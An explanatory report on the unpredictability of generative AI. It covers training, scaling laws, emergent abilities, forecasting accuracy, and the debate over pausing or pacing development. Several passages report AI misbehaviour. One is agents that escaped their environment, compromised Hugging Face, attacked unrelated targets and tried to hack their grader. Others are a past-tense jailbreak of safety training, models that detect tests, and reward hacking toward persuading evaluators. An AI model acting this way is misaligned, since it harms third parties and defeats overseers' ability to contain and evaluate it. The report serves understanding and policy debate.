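# Uncontrolled generative AI: why its development is hard to predict, and the case for and against limits and strict conditions

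## What do people mean when they call generative AI uncontrolled and hard to predict?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or actions after training on large amounts of data. The best-known kind is the large language model, which underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, officials and AI company employees have argued that developers are building these models faster than anyone can foresee or govern the results, so governments should limit the work or attach strict conditions to it. Opponents reply that the most serious dangers are speculative, that the proposed rules would fail, or that they would do more harm than good. Both sides use "unpredictable" and "uncontrolled" to mean several different things, and evidence about one meaning often doesn't settle questions about the others.

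### How developers make a generative model

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A leading model has billions or trillions of them. They set the strength of the connections in a neural network, which is made of simple processing units arranged in layers. The network takes in text, each layer transforms what it receives, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next word. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the stages by which developers arrive at the right numbers.

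Companies begin by collecting text, images and audio from across the internet and filtering out duplicates and some harmful material. In the next stage, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. Training reduces the measured error, which engineers call "loss", over billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which holds a lot of information but is a poor assistant.

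Developers then shape that raw material through further training, called post-training. They may train the model on selected examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. Sometimes the reward comes from people who compare answers and pick the better one; for mathematics and code, a program can check whether the answer is right. Developers have also trained recent models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which has greatly improved their performance on hard problems.

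Engineers then turn the model into a product. A chatbot consists of one or more models with a chat window, filters and perhaps access to the web. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner, with much less human supervision than a chatbot. A company may offer the system online, keep it for internal use, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

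Programmers write the rules that payroll software follows and can find the line responsible when it miscalculates overtime, but a language model learns to translate Portuguese or to decline to explain how to make a poison through training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its scores improve. Developers have a good deal of influence because they choose the data and the scores, but a score only approximates what they want. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Researchers also can't simply look inside a model to see what it has learned, because it spreads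 information across so many units that they often cannot trace how an input led to an output.

### Capability, pace and behaviour

Someone who calls generative AI unpredictable may mean that nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, how soon it will arrive, or how it will act once people use it.

Developers can forecast a larger model's loss well by using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that it is harder to predict which particular tasks the model will be able to carry out, much as the weather on a given day is harder to predict than seasonal averages. This uncertainty remains after training. The paper gives the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Players found inputs that made the game discuss any topic they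 liked, so a product that seemed suited to one purpose gave access to everything GPT-3 could do.

The pace of progress across the whole field depends on money, chips, data and new ideas, and on how much AI speeds up its own development. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Dramatic acceleration would depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help more. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process had begun across the industry and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer.

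A model's behaviour is what it does out of everything it could do. A model that can break into a computer may refuse to, do it when asked, or do it unasked. Small changes in wording or training can affect how a model behaves. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. They also describe models that, after being trained to sound warmer, became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, though their benchmark scores were almost the same as those of more reliable models.

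The case that most alarmed the industry came in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. Amodei says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The damage was slight, but he worried that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could have done catastrophic harm.

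The remedies for these kinds of ignorance differ. Testing before release can reveal an unexpected capability, but it is a weaker guide to behaviour because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now often distinguish tests from real use. Governments cannot learn from testing a finished model whether the next major advance is three months or three years away.

### Two meanings of "uncontrolled"

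The best-known warning on the subject, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risk. It describes an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control". The letter thus combines a complaint about how companies and governments behave with one about the systems themselves.

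People who call the models themselves uncontrolled mean that developers can influence what a model does but cannot guarantee it. Builders of aircraft or power stations often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Some people leading AI development agree. According to Axios, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

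Imperfect steering is a much weaker claim than "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues use that term only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this, though those abilities were improving. Their evidence ends before December 2025, so it predates the Hugging Face incident, a serious but reversible failure of containment.

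The other complaint is that developers face few binding rules. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, wrote of "unencumbered tech companies in an outright race" for customers and investment, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all (Karpf 2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) adds that governments often lack the knowledge to design and enforce rules because most of the experts work for the companies.

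Governments do impose some controls. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them and report incidents. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after US officials assessed its capabilities, as Fortune (2026) reported. Even so, Bengio and colleagues found early in 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary.

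Progress on one complaint doesn't necessarily help with the other. A company that fully controlled its models could still use them recklessly if no law prevented it. And a law requiring developers to guarantee safe behaviour would achieve little if nobody knew how to do so.

### Limits, conditions, pauses and pacing

A limit caps how capable models may become, how much computing power may be used to train them, or how fast capabilities may advance, however careful the developer is. A condition is something a developer must do or show before it may train, release or keep offering a model. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out legislative principles that contain both. The conditions include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access to a company), and the principles also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

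A strict condition can have the same effect as a limit. The 2023 letter called for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If no developer can meet that standard, the condition works as a ban until the science improves.

Pauses and pacing both limit AI development, but to different degrees. A pause halts training or research above a stated level of capability or computing power. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the proposed pause covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, and not other research or existing products. Pacing slows the advance of capabilities without halting it. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

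Calls for limits have shifted from pausing AI development towards pacing it, and more of them now come from people inside AI companies. The March 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months and gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but few heads of AI companies apart from Elon Musk signed it. Those heads did sign a later statement on AI risk, which called for no restrictions, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a guide to such appeals. In autumn 2025 another appeal sought to prohibit superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it was safe and strong public support for it; as of that October no AI company leader had signed. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Its text, which thezvi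 reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, does not demand an immediate slowdown. Amodei demanded one in September and followed it with the legislative principles in November, which met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### The argument for limits, premise by premise

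Supporters differ in emphasis, but their case has a common structure. "Limits" here includes strict conditions.

1. Prediction is poor: nobody can reliably say what new models will be able to do, how fast they will improve or how they will behave.
2. Control is imperfect, both developers' control over models and society's control over developers.
3. Some of the possible harms are grave and hard to reverse.
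4. Limits would lower the risk at an acceptable price.
5. So limits are justified.

Critics of (1) can cite the scaling laws, which Ganguli and colleagues themselves wrote had shifted development from trial and error towards predictable engineering. It is a separate question whether this predictability extends to the abilities people fear.

Some critics reject premise (2) because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others reject (3) because they doubt that AI systems will ever acquire the abilities a catastrophe would require. Bengio and colleagues report both views, as well as that of experts who find human extinction plausible. The evidence is stronger for some of the harms under (3) than for others. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, while the case for loss of control relies on laboratory studies and theory. Another group of critics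 does not dispute the need for regulation, but wants governments to deal with present harms such as scams, discrimination and fake imagery before speculative catastrophes.

(4) draws the most varied objections. One expert told CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear arms treaties. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, warned that definitions in current bills may not fit future models. Amodei accepts pacing but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Judgments of (4) can also change over time. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two would be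 very valuable now.

People can also agree on most of the facts and still dispute the step to (5), because they disagree about who must prove what. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center argues that governments cannot wait for complete information, since by then it may be too late. The Lawfare commentary draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lack of information, arguing that legislators should be humble about what they can usefully prescribe. Some critics find the conclusion too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the July 2026 letter played down the danger. In comments that thezvi quoted, Soares wrote that if experts disagreed as widely about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

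## Can developers predict what a new model will be able to do?

A company can usually afford to train a model at full size only once, so its engineers first train many smaller models and extrapolate from them. They can extrapolate the loss more accurately than any other quantity. To calculate it, they run the model over a large body of text and record the probability it gave to each token (a word or a piece of one) that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

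### What a scaling law predicts

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because many different words can reasonably follow "She opened the". A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b =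 0.28.

The researchers applied the analysis to Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. It implied that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, would perform better for the same amount of computing. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.08 for size and 0.16 for data, so the model's predicted loss is about 1.94.

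Suppose a developer has ten times as much training compute. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), so the developer must divide the increase between a larger model and more text. With the best division, both penalties shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b). For the Chinchilla exponents, ab/(a + b) = (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about 0.154, and 10^−0.154 is about 0.70, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss (the part above E) by about 30%. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, the reducible loss would fall from about 0.25 to 0.17 and the total loss from 1.94 to about 1.86.

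The typical probability the model gives the right token would rise from 14% to about 16%. Nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the larger model will be able to add three-digit numbers or find a flaw in a web browser. The loss is an average over recipes, court judgments, football reports, computer code and everything else in the text. Sums make up a tiny share of that text, so a model could go from hopeless to competent at arithmetic with hardly any effect on the average.

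Forecasts of loss also have limits. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original paper's plots and found that the published values fit that data poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had distorted the printed numbers. Margins of error as narrow as those stated would have required over 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably done fewer than 500. The 30% figure is therefore only a reasonable illustration.

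A formula that fits small models well can also leave predictions for large ones uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative values of E, A, B, a and b that matched four sets of real training results at least as well as the values from the standard procedure. They then extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The predictions of how much compute a developer would need to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit, but on artificial data two nearly optimal fits still differed by a factor of about 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap between the small and large models widened. Developers can therefore forecast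 the loss fairly well when the increase in compute is modest, but much less well when it is very large.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Ganguli and colleagues gave the first full account of the problem in 2022. They brought together four features of large generative models, most of which other researchers had already described. General performance improves smoothly as models grow, but performance on a specific task can jump. People can give a finished model any input they like, so its developers may not know about whole areas of its competence. Its outputs are also open-ended, and hard to predict even when the model, topic and task stay the same.

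Ganguli and colleagues' best-known example of a jump in ability is three-digit addition in GPT-3. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. Gopher's scores jumped similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model scored 60%. These examples are harmless, but they warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

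*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls such jumps emergent abilities, defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. Scores stay close to chance until models reach some threshold of scale, then rise well above chance. The paper lists dozens of examples, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The threshold for the same task varied between models. Arithmetic scores began to rise sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in GPT-3 but at about 10^23 in LaMDA, a Google model, and the paper notes that better training data could lower the threshold.

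One of their cases shows that specialists can misread a model's failure. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design but was trained with several times as much compute, later beat chance.

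### Does the jump come from the marking?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. For example, a task might require a ten-token answer and give a mark only if all ten tokens are right. If a model's chance of getting each token right is p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting the mark is p^10.

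| Chance that each token is right | Chance of a mark | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The model improves steadily down the left-hand column, but its all-or-nothing mark stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Counting the wrong tokens makes the steady progress visible. A short test can also hide progress. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions, and a researcher may conclude that it cannot do the task at all.

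Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by how many digits needed correcting, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models performed above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first. They even produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

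The calculation treats mistakes in different tokens as independent, although a mistake in one affects the chance of a mistake in the next, as they acknowledged in a footnote. It still reproduces the published curves well. This is reassuring for safety, because if abilities build up gradually, a developer who measures partial progress can see a dangerous one coming. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, presented the result as a reason to stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities.

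### What the objection leaves unexplained

A smooth curve fitted after the fact does not show that anyone could have predicted the results. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while scores were still near zero, but said this did not let them predict the scale at which scores would rise. To predict that, a developer would need to know how a partial measure such as loss will change with scale and what level it must reach for the model to complete the task.

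It also often matters whether a model gets the whole task right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and an attack program that is 90% right may do nothing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail measure but rises continuously under a finer one. The answer hardly matters to someone deciding whether to release a model, because that decision depends on whether the pass rate was foreseeable.

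Results on multiple-choice tests show why developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve such tests. The probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, among all possible continuations, was closely correlated with the compute used to train it. On one science exam, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, as the test does, that share fell to about 40%. Converting the result into right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

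Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong one 0.10. A larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the small model did. A forecaster would therefore need to predict how the probability of every wrong option changes with scale. Replacing the right-or-wrong mark with the Brier score, a continuous measure that had made some jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, did not restore the lost predictability, because a smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate.

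Some jumps also remain when researchers change the measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and a comparable Chinese exam in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Performance began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain point, whether they used accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes that appeared together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Those are properties of the text that small models produce, though, and are very different from useful or dangerous skills.

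*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives the clearest example of a true threshold. A transformer (the standard design for language models) needs a minimum number of layers to solve the paper's artificial retrieval problem, whichever scoring rule is used. Researchers could predict such a threshold, and work out which models were big enough to pass it, if they knew what internal mechanisms the task required, but for most real tasks they don't know this.

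The two sides thus disagree less about forecasting than the word "mirage" suggests. Many reported jumps do come from harsh marking and small tests, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists under different measures, test questions and prompts. But the objection shows only that ability can improve gradually even when scores jump. It doesn't give developers a way to use that gradual improvement to predict reliably how a model will do on a given task.

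### How often does a single task follow a trend?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used results from an earlier project, in which other researchers had trained models of various sizes and tested them on 46 established tasks. They counted the tasks on which the score followed a straight line after they applied a simple mathematical transformation to the loss. On those tasks, a developer could measure small models and extend the line to a large one.

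Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, behaved this way. The other 28 fell into five patterns:

- In inverse scaling, models got worse at the task as their loss improved.
- In nonmonotonic scaling, scores changed direction along the way.
- In noisy scaling, there was a trend, but the results scattered too widely around it.
- Trendless tasks showed no clear relationship between score and loss.
- In breakthrough scaling, scores followed an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extend from its flat early part.

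Emergent abilities, in the usual sense of the term, fit the last pattern, so sudden jumps are only one way a forecast can fail.

A trend that is regular in one experiment can also be irregular in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks across two projects and found different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one project and followed a regular trend in the other. The projects differed in details such as the model's architecture and the number of answer choices. Results also depended on the text researchers used to measure loss. One set of training data looked better than another when they measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

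The paper's evidence comes from two existing projects, which may share unnoticed biases. It describes scaling laws for tasks as unreliable under current practice, and compares the situation with the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how. Some of the irregularity clearly comes from the experiments. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because the models were too similar in loss, but showed one in the other project, where they varied more. The models in one project had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than any frontier model. The 39% figure applies to this set of tasks and models, and does not measure how often a leading company's private forecasts succeed.

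A model's average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than its performance on any one of them. The researchers who ran the original 46 tests found clearer trends in the combined results of dozens of tasks than in individual tasks. That average may be enough for someone planning an investment, but it is much less useful for judging whether the next model will be able to help design a pathogen. Other broad measures of progress, such as time horizons, have the same limitation.

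### More hopeful results

Loss would be a better guide to ability if any two models with the same loss could do the same things. Du and colleagues' tipping points suggest that this is close to true. If so, a developer who can forecast a model's loss could estimate when it will reach a known tipping point. But somebody has to find the tipping point first, and testing models that have not yet reached it reveals little about where it is. The method therefore works better for predicting further progress in an ability that models already have than for warning of a new one.

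*Small-Scale Experiments: Are We There Yet?* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on a similar finding. Earlier research had shown that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal loss, even if their size and design differ. The paper's October 2026 version reports that experiments can reveal a scaling law using models with only 4 million parameters, each of which takes less than an hour to train on a single chip.

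Earlier researchers had often failed to find reliable laws at such small sizes because, according to the paper, they had not tuned their models enough. Before each training run, engineers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the weights. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. When the team tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could see no law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately from models of 4 to 34 million parameters and confirm it on a model with 268 million.

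This helps engineers compare two designs with little compute, but it is less useful for anticipating dangers, as the paper makes clear. Repeating the estimate with fresh samples produced laws that agreed near the data but diverged further from it, mainly because they implied different values of E. The link between loss and ability also breaks when the training data change, which rules out a simple comparison between a company's current model and a successor trained on a new mixture. The paper's advice is for researchers who want to improve a model and do not need to know in advance what it will be able to do.

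Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, leave the loss out. They collected test results for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, most of them with further training after pretraining. For any given amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, which describes what good developers can achieve with that much compute. At 10^24 FLOP, for instance, this score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

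The team fitted the boundary to the models of one period and applied it to those of the next to check whether it could serve as a forecast. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is encouraging, because researchers had been unable to predict results on these tests when they looked at individual models. But the check is a less impressive guide to the frontier for three reasons. The later periods were only three months long. The team compared models only within the range of compute that the earlier models had covered, so it did not test predictions at larger scales. And the fitted curve was wrong by 2.2 points on average, only 1.4 points better than a crude forecast that ignored compute.

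### Gains from training after pretraining

The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, which is now an important source of progress in mathematics and programming. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes how large-scale reinforcement learning moved models from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy. Such gains could surprise developers even if they had predicted the pretraining loss exactly.

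In the results that Zhang and colleagues collected, models fresh from pretraining came close on knowledge tests to the best scores anyone achieved with the same compute. They fell far short on hard mathematics and on following instructions, where later training made a large difference. Mathematics was also where the best score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rose on the hard problems from about 3% at the start of the period to about 94% at the end. A forecaster who assumed that later training would continue to work as it did at the start would have greatly underestimated the later scores.

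These figures combine the effects of reinforcement learning, better data and other improvements, and newer models of the same size may also have been trained on more text. They do not isolate what reinforcement learning contributed, or show how well its effect on a particular model can be forecast. On a test of professional knowledge, the boundary looked stable from one quarter to the next, but small, regular changes added up, and the attainable score for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 15% to 52% over the whole period. This complicates laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate, since the same amount of compute can produce a much more capable model a few years later.

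### Abilities that people find after release

In 2022, researchers reported that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could solve reasoning problems much better if the prompt led it to write out its steps before answering. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, did not change the model's weights, so the model had had this ability for two years before anyone knew how to prompt for it. Wei and colleagues list more than a dozen similar techniques, some of which need only a prompt and others a little extra training.

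Many of these techniques only work on large models, which makes them hard to discover in advance. Chain-of-thought prompting was no better than ordinary prompting until models were trained with about 10^23 FLOP. Training on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones, although another team soon made it work in smaller models of a different design. An engineer who first tried either method on a small model might well have abandoned it.

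Tools and extra information have a similar effect. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which every task has a maximum reliability that depends on how much of the right answer the input determines. Part of the shortfall from perfect reliability comes from information that exists but is missing from the prompt. For example, if a model is asked why a company's software crashes but cannot see the code, no amount of training will make up for the missing information. Connecting the model to the code raises the maximum, and worked examples and database searches can also raise it. A tool that checks the work at each stage helps in a different way, by stopping early errors from spoiling everything that follows. The theory explains how the same weights can be harmless in a chat window and much more capable inside an agent, but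 it concerns what is achievable and does not predict how well a particular model will use a particular tool.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, changes a model's weights. Ganguli and colleagues observed that letting many people fine-tune a model greatly increases the range of things it may be able to do and makes that range harder to predict or constrain. Zhang and colleagues' results support this. Many of the models they studied were built from the same base model, and so shared the same pretraining compute, but their scores varied a great deal.

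A test before release therefore measures a model together with the prompts, tools and extra training that the testers used. Success shows that the model has an ability, but failure shows only that the testers' methods did not bring it out. The result is a lower limit on what the model can do, and other people with more time or better techniques may find that it can do more.

All-or-nothing scoring is another reason for caution, because it can miss rare successes. A model that completes a harmful task once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero in an ordinary test. An attacker who can run it a thousand times and recognise a success has a better than even chance of getting one. Testers can use the work on metrics to guard against this, by giving credit for partial progress and making many attempts at the tasks that matter most. They can also use the best prompts and tools available,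 fine-tune the model for the dangerous task to see how far it gets, and assume that outsiders will do somewhat better.

None of these precautions can cover a technique that nobody has invented yet, so an assessment can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A company that runs the model on its own computers can repeat the tests when a new technique appears, and restrict or withdraw the model if the results are bad. A developer that has published the weights can repeat the tests too, but it can't restrict or withdraw the copies that other people have already downloaded.

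## How well has the pace of AI progress been forecast?

The pace of the whole field might be easier to forecast than the next model's abilities, because averages over many tasks are easier to extrapolate than single abilities. Forecasters have now published enough dated, numerical predictions to check this. Most of them underestimated how fast AI would progress, while several heads of AI companies overestimated it.

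### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what several groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at forecasting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI specialists came closer but also expected slower progress. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

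Some of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most about the first two tests in this table, so the typical forecaster's error on them was even larger.

| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
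| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

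Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

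Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts underestimated progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, Todd expected scores to rise by equal amounts when they were multiplying. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 8% after another year, while doubling every six months gives 16%.

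Todd reviewed a selection of forecasts, including several of his own. Many concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and models have improved especially fast, so the review is better evidence about those fields than about AI in general.

Some sceptics have also made confident forecasts that turned out badly. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a well-known critic of the industry, called Meta a dying company. Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025. But this forecast was about business, and a company can grow whether or not its AI models improve.

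### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-documented forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, in which AI takes over programming, then research, and reaches superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own group's scenario. They found that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, but that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, changes that the scenario fitted into 12 months would take about 18. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%.

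The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping similar predictions together gave 58% to 66%, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario was also too cautious in places. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month.

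Forecasts of the length of task that AI models can complete 80% of the time have been both too early and too late. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that a graph of the *AI 2027* scenario's forecasting model showed tasks of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had reached 25 minutes, and the commenter could not see how any model would reach four hours in time. None did, but models passed three hours in April 2026. The scenario's forecast was several months too early, while forecasters who expected three hours by the end of 2026 were eight months too late.

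Heads of AI companies seem to have forecast less accurately, judging by AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent public predictions. Of the five predictions it had settled by August 2026, only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four overestimated the pace of progress. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete. Dario Amodei had said AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year.

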